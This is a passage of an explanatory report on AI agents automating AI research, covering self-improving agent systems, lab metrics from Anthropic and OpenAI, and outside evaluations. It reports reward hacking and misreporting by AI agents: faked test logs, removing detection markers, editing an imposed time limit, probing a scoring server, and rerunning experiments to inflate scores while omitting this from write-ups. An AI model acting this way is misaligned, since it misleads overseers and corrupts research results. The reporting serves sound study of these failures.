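| Test | B takes 96 seconds, C crashes, D takes 104 and E takes 62 | Software, using the engineer's rule |
| Select | E and B go through, while A, C and D drop out | Software, using the engineer's rule |
| Inspect | E turns out to check its accuracy on only the 100 easiest questions | The engineer, if anyone looks |

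E could do this because the accuracy check was in the script the model was allowed to edit. If nobody inspects E, the next round builds on it, and the versions derived from it keep the shortcut. The recorded times may keep falling even though real training gets no faster.

If the engineer catches it, the fix is to move the check somewhere the model can't edit, which puts B in the lead. But training times vary from run to run, so the engineer also has to decide how many repeats to require before counting a four-second gain. If B takes 96, 101 and 100 seconds on three runs, its average is 99 seconds and the gain is only one second.

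### Agents that improve training code

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published autoresearch, a popular project in which an AI agent experiments with the code that trains a small language model. The agent edits the code, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improved, and repeats the process all night. The person running the project doesn't edit the training code. Karpathy (2026) says the person writes text files that give the agents their context and instructions, then wakes up to a log of experiments.

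Three months later, Recursive, the start-up with the large Amazon contract, used the same task to show what its own system could do. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes software that proposes an idea, implements it, runs the experiment, checks the result and uses what it learned to choose the next experiment. It runs many lines of research at once and combines the promising ones. Recursive reported records on three benchmarks:

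| Benchmark | Goal | Previous best | Recursive's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoChat Autoresearch | Best small language model from five minutes of training (lower is better) | 0.9372 | 0.9109 |
| NanoGPT Speedrun | Least time to train a small model to a set standard | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |
| SOL-ExecBench | Fastest kernels, where 1.0 is the estimated limit of the hardware | 0.699 | 0.754 |

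The first row measures bits per byte, which is roughly how many bits of information the model still needs to identify each character of unseen text. The previous best result came from a public project in which several dozen people and hundreds of their agents worked together. Recursive removed some minor reward hacks from that earlier solution before comparing it with its own, and averaged the earlier solution's score over ten runs that differed only in their random seeds.

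In a second test, Recursive started the system from a plain, unoptimised model. It improved the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, slightly better than the public project's best. Recursive warns against concluding that the system rediscovered years of human work from scratch, because the language models inside it may already know many of the published tricks. The best solutions combined many changes, including a richer form of short-term memory, different attention settings and adjustments to the training algorithm. Inventing a new training method is harder than combining known tricks, and when Epoch AI tested agents on inventing one, they fell far short of a recent human result.

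Recursive also acknowledges that it chose benchmarks with clear metrics, little random variation and quick feedback, which make gains easier to achieve. A change that helps a model trained for five minutes on one chip may do nothing for a model trained for months on thousands of chips, and none of the three benchmarks tests for that. Still, beating a record that dozens of people and their agents had already lowered is a real result, and Recursive released code from the runs so others can inspect it.

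Others have got similar results with off-the-shelf agents. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code worked on a branch of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. The agents could change only the training algorithm and a few related settings. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips, the record stood at 2,930 steps, against a human best of 2,990. The 2% improvement used a lot of computing power, though Prime Intellect says the chips would otherwise have sat idle.

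In most of these systems, the language model proposing the changes doesn't learn anything permanent from the results. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) adds that learning, returning to Zoph and Le's idea. A language model proposes research ideas in words, other software turns them into code and runs them, and the results serve as the reward for training the language model. It takes the place of Zoph and Le's controller, and can propose anything it can describe instead of choosing from a menu.

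### An agent that edits its own code

In 2025 Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and their colleagues, including Recursive's co-founder Jeff Clune, built a software system that improves itself and described it in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. The title refers to an older proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a "Gödel machine" that would rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the change would help. Nobody can prove that for most changes to a real AI system, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test.

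The Darwin Gödel Machine changes the code around an agent's language model (its tools, its prompts and the steps it follows) and leaves the model alone. It starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. Each of 80 rounds produces one new agent:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chances and having many children lowers them, but every agent keeps some chance.
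2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's benchmark attempts and suggests a feature that would have helped.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates the child.
4. The child attempts ten coding tasks, and more if it does well.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Otherwise the system discards it.

The agents' scores rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which tests whether they can fix real problems in Python software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had added better editing tools, ways to handle long inputs, and a step for reviewing their own work.

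Zhang and colleagues argue that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at improving agents, since editing an agent's code is itself a coding task. To support this, they ran a comparison in which the original agent made the modifications in every generation. That run did worse, which is decent evidence that improved agents were making better changes.

An agent that codes well could still produce poor descendants. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, one of the successors covered in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), tries to address this by judging agents on the promise of their whole line of descendants, whereas the original system selects mainly on an agent's own score.

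People also chose the benchmarks, and the agents couldn't alter the archive or the rule for picking parents. The language model stayed the same throughout. Zhang and colleagues say the approach could in principle extend to agents that rewrite their own training scripts, but they left that for later because training a large model costs so much. Newer language models have since passed 50% on SWE-bench with tools about as simple as the first agent's, so the language model, which the system couldn't change, turned out to matter more than the parts it could. Later systems have loosened some of the other restrictions. Hyperagents, for example, lets the agents edit the modification procedure too, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

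The Darwin Gödel Machine also produced agents that cheated. Sakana AI, which took part in the project, described agents that claimed to have run tests on their code when they hadn't, and that wrote fake logs showing the tests had passed. The researchers then asked the system to fix this habit, and measured its progress using special markers in the logs that showed when an agent had really used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the detector could no longer identify false claims. Script E used the same trick in the example above, but here the measure was supposed to catch cheating. The researchers discovered the removal by reading the archive, which records every change to every agent.

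A more recent system, AIDE², ran for eight days without supervision and kept seven successive improved versions of itself, according to *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), an overview published on Huxiu (虎嗅网). The improved versions also did better on tasks they hadn't seen, and hidden tests reduced their reward hacking but didn't eliminate it. But according to the overview, nobody has shown that the seventh version is better than the first at producing the next version.

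### Agents working on an open research problem

In April 2026, researchers working with Anthropic gave agents an AI safety problem with no agreed solution. People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and it is hard to train a model well without being able to tell good answers from bad ones. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small-scale stand-in for this problem, in which a strong model learns from data labeled by a weaker model that makes many mistakes. The aim is to get the strong model as close as possible to the performance it would have reached with correct labels.

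They scored each method by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (strong model's score using weak labels − weak model's score) / (strong model's score using correct labels − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong model would get 80% with correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23, or 64.6% in this example. Nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, a total of 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97, or 79.4%. The agents proposed ideas, trained models, analysed the results and shared their findings on a forum. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

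The gap between the researchers and the agents is smaller than it looks. If the two researchers worked ten-hour days, they spent about 140 hours in total, less than a fifth of the agents' 800. They were also adapting methods from the literature, while the agents could invent their own. But a lab can easily buy another 800 agent-hours for $18,000 and can't easily hire five more researchers for a week, so the difference in hours may not matter much to the lab.

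People still made most of the important decisions. They picked a problem where success is measured by one number, and they chose the models, datasets and scoring. They also gave each agent a different, loosely described direction to start from, which helped a great deal. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the strong model learn from its own answers, and scored lower. Agents given a fixed sequence of planning, coding and testing did worse than agents given no workflow, because those that set their own order ran small experiments first and dropped bad ideas early.

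The agents also found ways to score well that none of the researchers had predicted. They could submit answers to a scoring server as often as they liked, so some worked out correct labels by changing a single answer and checking whether the score went up. On the maths data, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, which made the weak model's labels unnecessary. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see if they worked. The researchers blocked some of these methods, but the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work.

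The agents could make unlimited submissions, so some of that 0.97 probably reflects how well they had learned this particular test. Results on datasets that the agents hadn't used while developing their methods are better evidence. The researchers tested two of the methods on such datasets, allowing changes to their settings but not to the methods themselves. The better one scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, according to figures quoted in Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The coding result was still double what the human-tuned methods achieved. The other method worked on maths but failed on coding.

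Anthropic then tried one of the agents' stronger methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's real training system. This method had scored 0.78 and was not the one that had scored 0.97. It improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they set it up badly, and they tried only one simple way of getting the model's judgements. One failed attempt with one method is weak evidence about the others, but the experiment has not yet produced a demonstrated gain on a production model.

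The most encouraging finding for human oversight is that people could follow the agents' ideas. One method, for instance, trains the strong model first on the examples where the weak model was most confident, then on the rest. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking such ideas than they would have needed to think of them. They don't expect the ideas to stay this easy to follow if labs reward agents only for results, and they suggest training agents to keep their work legible.

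### Choosing the question as well

All of the systems above were trying to raise or lower a number. Most research has no such number, and much of the work is deciding what is worth finding out. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), published in Nature, presents The AI Scientist, which tries to automate that decision as well. It comes up with an idea in machine learning, writes the code, runs the experiments, draws the graphs, writes the paper and reviews it.

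In the first release, according to Sakana AI, the researchers gave the system working code to start from, such as a simple training run for a small language model, and it looked for something interesting to do with that code. They left more up to the system in later versions. To score the papers, the team built an "Automated Reviewer", a language model following instructions. This uses an AI's opinion in place of the missing numerical measure of quality, and a reviewer built on the same kind of model as the author may well share the author's blind spots.

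The team also picked three of the system's papers and submitted them for human review at a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored above the workshop's acceptance threshold, but none would have met the conference's higher standard. The successful paper reported that a particular technique had failed to improve how neural networks learn, a finding that The Point's *AI scientists are changing research institutions* (2026) calls "unusually underwhelming". Sound negative results can still be useful, and this workshop specifically welcomed them. But the finding didn't improve any AI system, whereas AlphaEvolve, using starting code and an evaluator supplied by people, had already shortened Gemini's training.

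The AI Scientist was also an early example of an agent trying to change the limits that people set for it. When Sakana AI tested the first version in 2024, some experiments ran past their time limit. The system tried to edit its code to extend the limit instead of making the code run faster.

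## What the leading labs measure about their own work

Outsiders can inspect the code that Recursive released from its benchmark runs, but they can't tell from it how much of a frontier lab's daily research is now done by AI. Only the labs have the records that could be used to measure this, such as their code repositories, chat logs and computing bills. Anthropic and OpenAI published several measurements based on these records between June and November 2026. Many rely on one AI model to judge another's work.

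### How much of the code AI writes

By May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its shared codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Anthropic published these figures in its June essay on AI that builds itself. It counts the lines it can trace to Claude and says the tracing has gaps, so the true share may be higher. Ordinary software that generates files automatically produced some of the remaining lines.

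The amount of code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as agents worked for longer without help. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic reported in its October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

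The jump from 8 times to 45 times in one quarter is a good reason to distrust lines of code as a measure of progress. It is very unlikely that Anthropic's engineers got more than five times as much done in the summer as in the spring. Part of the jump may come from a difference in counting. The June figure describes the typical engineer, and a few people running dozens of agents each would raise an average much more than they would raise the typical figure. Agents can also write a lot of code, including code that is longer than necessary or that nobody would have bothered to write before.

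Anthropic says even the 8-fold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent a third of the week writing code and the rest planning, reviewing and talking to colleagues. If agents now write the code instantly, the same work takes two-thirds of a week, so the engineer is 1.5 times as productive, whether the agents produce 8 or 45 times as many lines.

The share and the amount are also hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote 90% of the code and each engineer contributed 45 times as much as in 2024, the other 10% would be 4.5 times everything an engineer contributed that year. People are unlikely to type several times as much as they used to while also directing agents. Much of that 10% is probably Claude's unlabelled work or automatically generated files, in which case people write even less of the code by hand than the 90% figure implies.

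Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In April 2025 he gave a figure of well over 30%, this time for code in which people had accepted AI suggestions. Both figures are too old to compare with Anthropic's from 2026, and accepting a suggestion while typing is quite different from giving an agent a whole task.

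A high code share is also compatible with several levels on Epoch AI's scale. An engineer might specify every function and read every line, or might describe a goal and approve whatever Claude writes. Both approaches would add the same number of lines to Claude's share.

### Two tests of research skill

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it tests how much the model can speed up code that trains a small AI model. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again, and the code must still pass the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3 times. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, achieved about 52 times. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times.

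If the original code took 520 seconds to run, Opus 4 would cut that to about 173 seconds, the skilled person to 130, and Mythos Preview to 10. This is a large improvement within a year. The comparison between models is fair because the task and the checks stayed the same and software measured the times.

The 52-fold speed-up is much less meaningful by itself. Enormous speed-ups are possible when the original code is slow, and Anthropic warns against treating the result as a gain in real training speed. Production code usually has far less room for improvement. When AlphaEvolve sped up part of Gemini's training, for example, the total time fell by 1%. The comparison with humans also covers only a day's work, so it doesn't show what an expert could achieve in a month.

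Speeding up code is a well-defined goal, but researchers spend much of their time on problems where it isn't clear what to try next. Anthropic tested Claude models on such problems using real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers used Claude Code for open-ended investigations, such as why a model did badly on a benchmark. The company found 129 moments where the researcher took a detour that didn't work out. It then showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked each one for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

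Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64%. With only 129 moments, chance could move either score by about eight points. The improvement is probably real, but it could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

The 64% comes from moments that Anthropic picked because a person had gone wrong, so it does not mean that Claude has better research judgement than the company's staff. In a footnote, Anthropic reports a second set of 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong. In that set, the judge preferred the models' suggestions about 20% of the time.

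An ordinary working day mixes both kinds of moment, so neither percentage describes it. If a researcher went astray at one decision in ten and chose well at the other nine, Claude's suggestion would be better about 24% of the time. That could still be useful if the researcher knew when to follow it, but the detours in this test could be identified only in hindsight.

The second set provides a partial check on the judge. A Claude that automatically favoured other Claudes would have preferred the model's suggestion much more often than this judge did when the researcher was doing well. The check doesn't rule out a milder bias, such as a preference for suggestions written the way Claude writes.

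### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes how the company built it:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
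2. It grouped them into a tree of 542 categories, of which 378 are at the most specific level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out these tasks and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude model graded the tasks from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (fully autonomous).

The index then weights the tasks by human working time, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

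In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work (AL4), up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. At least 64% was therefore at AL3, so the most common arrangement at Anthropic that month was still a person in charge of an AI that did a lot of the work.

The weighting can change the result considerably. If Claude leads five of ten tasks, and those five take 10 hours of human time in total while the other five take 30, Claude leads half of the tasks but only a quarter of the work. Weighting by time is sensible, since otherwise fixing a typo would count as much as debugging a training run. But if the weights follow the hours that people currently spend, a task counts for less as Claude takes it over and people spend less time on it, so the index can understate how far automation has gone.

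The sharp rise since February may partly come from the cut-off between AL3 and AL4. If many tasks sat just below that line in February and Claude then got slightly better at all of them, they could cross it within a few months and push the index up by 20 points, even though no engineer's work had changed much. An average grade across all the work would show whether this happened. Anthropic also drew its list of tasks from July, so the list fits the summer better than February, when staff may have spent time on jobs that agents have since made unnecessary.

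Another problem is that Claude is grading Claude's work. The line between AL3 and AL4 is so blurry that a slightly generous grader could misclassify a lot of work. People could check for this by grading a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators verify its metrics from inside the company, which could include a check like this.

The finding that no work was graded AL5 is more reliable, because a generous grader would be more likely to give the top grade too often than too rarely. But it is only modestly reassuring for oversight, because the grades don't measure how carefully people check AL4 work.

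### What OpenAI's agents finish by themselves

OpenAI measures how often agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them, and how often a human intervenes. For *Research acceleration* (2026), the September post that announced its "research intern", OpenAI used an AI classifier to read records of agents' work, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent succeeded. It excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But for tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half of the successes over the previous six months involved at least one human intervention.

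OpenAI defines an "intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that needs someone to correct it halfway through a task can still meet that definition.

OpenAI's follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), used a stricter measure that counts only tasks agents completed without human intervention. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it estimated that 46% met this standard in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Some of the remaining tasks may have needed only a small correction.

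Success rates differed widely from the average depending on the kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users. A plausible reason is that a monitoring agent mostly has to notice problems, whereas serving code has to be both correct and fast under heavy load.

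OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Because success rates differ so much between tasks, this could change the overall rate substantially even if agents never improved. For example, if agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, increasing monitoring from a fifth of the tasks to three-fifths would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 57%.

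The bias could also run the other way. OpenAI found in September that researchers were giving agents higher-level and longer tasks than before. If the tasks within each time band also got harder, the doubling from 23% to 46% understates the improvement. OpenAI could separate the two effects by rerunning a fixed set of old tasks with each new model, much as Anthropic does with its speed-up test.

Anthropic has a similar measure for its own staff's Claude Code sessions, and the measure has the same weakness. A Claude judge counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended problems, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. This figure isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because the two companies sort tasks differently and use different judges.

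OpenAI's 46% is also not comparable to the 26% in Anthropic's index, which is a share of the measured research and development work. The 46% covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so a lab that delegated a single easy task could score 100%.

### How much researchers use agents

OpenAI also publishes how much AI its researchers use, valued at the prices it charges outside customers. The median researcher used over $600 worth a day in mid-August 2026 and $2,400 worth by October, when a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Luke Emberson of Epoch AI calculates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of the researchers' usage has recently grown at that rate.

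These are list prices, not what OpenAI pays to run the models. EconoTimes notes that the total can rise because people give agents more work, but also because they switch to a more expensive model or because the software around the model makes it write more. A researcher's agent that runs all night without making progress also adds to the total.

Running time has the same flaw. In August, OpenAI's research organisation ran its agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the human total. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) points out that the figure counts neither discoveries nor successful experiments. The increase therefore doesn't show that research became several times faster. By the November post, agents were running for an average of 5.7 workdays per researcher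 per day, and for more than two-thirds of researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents at once.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list of research tasks. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a very small share.

OpenAI measured this output in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, which understates the role of planning. An agent can write thousands of tokens of code to test an idea, while the advice to drop the idea might take twenty. Still, the result fits OpenAI's statement that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

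The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached a record in August. OpenAI had much more computing power than the year before, so the increase isn't due to agents alone.

Some of the best evidence in the September post is how often OpenAI's researchers ask colleagues for help. They post in an internal channel when they need technical help from another team, and the number of posts has been falling. Several teams that held office hours for colleagues with broken experiments noticed fewer people coming, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI says that, to its knowledge, the questions haven't moved to another channel run by people. This evidence is useful because researchers don't skip office hours to make AI look good, and it doesn't rely on a model to grade anything. It is fairly convincing evidence that agents have taken over a lot of the troubleshooting, though it doesn't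 show how much faster the research is going.

### How much faster the staff think they are

Both companies have surveyed their employees. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway.

Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and the company cites research by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. An afternoon when an agent finished two days of work is easier to notice than the total time lost to short waits, failed attempts and corrections.

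OpenAI asked 101 people in a survey what they would give up to keep their frontier coding agents. The median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power.

The headcount answer suggests a much smaller gain than Anthropic's poll. If 60 people with these agents are worth as much as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. At the poll's gain of 4 times, 25 people would be enough. The calculation is crude because a team's output isn't proportional to its size and people dislike giving up colleagues, even hypothetically. They might also have imagined using older agents rather than none. But the difference between 1.7 and 4 is a good reason not to base a forecast on either number.

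Estimates of time saved are also misleading when the work wouldn't have been done without AI. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's systems by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic gives this as an example of work that people wouldn't otherwise have done, so the gain was the value of the fixes, not four years of someone's time.

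OpenAI's interviews give a more mixed picture than its usage figures. Researchers criticised the agents' judgement and complained about "AI slop", according to The Rundown AI. They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, an earlier flagship model, but said OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in coming up with ideas would last. These accounts are anecdotal, but they cover who had the ideas, which lines of code and running time can't measure.

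### What the companies choose to publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both have reasons to prefer high numbers. Investors will pay more for a lab that seems close to automating its own research, and Anthropic gave the 45-fold figure in a document for potential shareholders. A company can be liable for false statements in such a filing, so the count is probably accurate, but that doesn't make lines of code a better measure. OpenAI also wants the law to require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and the case for such a law is stronger if progress is fast.

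On the other hand, a company that only wanted to impress people would have left out several of these results. Anthropic didn't have to test the moments where its researchers had chosen well, and OpenAI didn't have to publish the 25% for serving code or its researchers' complaints about slop. These admissions make the posts more credible, but readers still can't tell which other measurements the companies took and decided not to publish.

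Of these figures, the rise in scores on Anthropic's speed-up test is the least vulnerable to the objections, because software scores the test and the task stays the same. But it is weak evidence of how much of a lab's research AI does. Anthropic's code share is reliable evidence of who writes its code, and the quieter support channels at OpenAI are good evidence about troubleshooting.

The automation index comes closest to measuring the share of research that is automated, but the 26% could easily be off by ten points in either direction. It is more certain that the share has risen, since a grader would have to be very inconsistent to produce a rise from under 1% if nothing had changed. OpenAI's 46% calls for similar caution. The staff's multipliers and the 45-fold rise in code are the weakest evidence of how much faster research has become.

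Better access for outsiders could settle some of this, but it also has limits. When METR examined how much research at Anthropic had accelerated, the company had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a sensible reason, and it will apply to most evidence of how well AI research automation works.

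## What outside researchers have tested and found

Researchers outside the labs can avoid redactions by testing publicly available models. They can choose the tasks and publish what they like, but they can't see how a lab works. METR instead sent staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks. The results seem to conflict at first, because agents working alone do badly at original research, yet Anthropic's models appear to be improving about twice as fast as before.

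### Reinventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether an agent can invent a machine-learning method as good as one that people invented recently. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method from the paper *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026).

SDPO addresses a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a single score for each attempt. If a 200-line program crashes because of one bad line, the whole program scores zero, and training discourages the good lines along with the bad one. But the computer usually returns an error message too. SDPO shows the model this message and recalculates how likely the model would be to write each piece of its original attempt. The bad line becomes much less likely and the rest changes little. Training then moves the model towards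 these revised probabilities, so that it avoids the mistake next time without needing the message.

Owen and Bye gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours and asked them for a new post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access. The models had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to stop.

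The score is the share of SDPO's improvement over the baseline that an agent's own method achieved. If the baseline scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, a method that scored 51.5 would get 15%, which is what Sol got. A generous reading would give Sol 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower, and part of the gain came from outside the task's scope. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods it had access to. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

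Both agents made their results look better than they were. When they couldn't make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. Suppose a method's score typically varies by one point from run to run. The best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true level on average, which is as large as Sol's whole gain in the example above. Both models recognised in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its own as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, although these did very little. They barely acknowledged the existing work they drew on.

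Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of the AI's research carefully, which reduces the value of delegating it. A manager who read only the write-ups would have believed that both projects had succeeded.

Newer models came out before Epoch AI finished the study, and one of them, GPT-6 Astra, scored highest of all. Its training data probably included the SDPO paper, so the score could reflect memory and is much weaker evidence that Astra can invent things. Astra searched the starting code for "SDPO" and built its method from a partial reconstruction, without mentioning where the idea came from. Low scores are still informative, because the agents evidently struggled to make the method work even when they had the right idea. Fable 5.1 also seemed to know the method, but it gave up on implementing it after several negative experiments. Fable 5 fell short of the original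 result even when Owen and Bye gave it the paper's text.

SDPO is a demanding standard because it is one of the ideas that succeeded. Most human researchers with 3,000 GPU-hours wouldn't invent anything as good either, so Sol's score of 15% doesn't mean that it is 15% as good as a typical researcher. The test also covers only one method so far, and Epoch AI plans to expand it.

Agents do better when the target is to make something faster, but cheating is still a problem. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on training a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible on one chip. Fable was the best at both the task and "specification gaming", another name for reward hacking.

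### Two questions from unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research with no score to improve. They took the central questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 got one question at a time, with six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU credits and full web access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

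One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained on. A hospital might need this if it used a model developed on patients from another town.

The agents handled the engineering very well. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers fixed one bug in the software around the model, but the agents overcame every other technical obstacle themselves. Nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

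The researchers rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the detection paper 1. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre" and thought the results came from choices made after the fact. The detection agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and argued that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the detection paper, called this argument "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both papers were also hard to read, and both exceeded the conference's page limit, which alone would have disqualified them.

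The agents' initial ideas were good, and both authors thought they resembled their own early approaches. But the agents tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets and dropped them when the tests failed. They started with the most ambitious idea, so each hasty rejection left them with something less interesting. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The detection agent ruled out six approaches in its first fourteen hours and never reconsidered what to try, although it had more than four days left. Both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent.

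Criticism didn't help the agents much. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, whereas a good researcher who kept getting the same rejection would eventually question the whole approach.

Unlike Epoch AI's agents, these didn't cheat in any significant way. They gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Helper agents invented or misreported a result five times, but the main agent, which was instructed to check their work, caught all five. Epoch AI's agents may have behaved differently because they had a number they could inflate by rerunning experiments. If so, honest behaviour on one kind of task is weak evidence of honest behaviour on another.

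Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also spent months answering the same questions in their own way, which may have made them less receptive to other approaches. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. NeurIPS rejects most human submissions too, so an agent could fall short of its standard and still do useful work. But these papers were well below borderline, and a repeat of the detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way.

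*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes agents that chose their own research questions and produced five papers without any research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers good enough or borderline for a workshop, but low in novelty. Nobody calibrated those reviewers against human decisions, so their ratings are uncertain.

Kirgis and colleagues left out Fable 5, then Anthropic's strongest public model, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities on frontier AI research. If the same limits applied in Epoch AI's test, Fable 5's poor result there may understate what Anthropic's own staff can do with the model.

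### From developer trials to a team inside Anthropic

METR's first well-known study in this area, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), measured ordinary software work. METR recruited 16 developers to complete 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and decided at random which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

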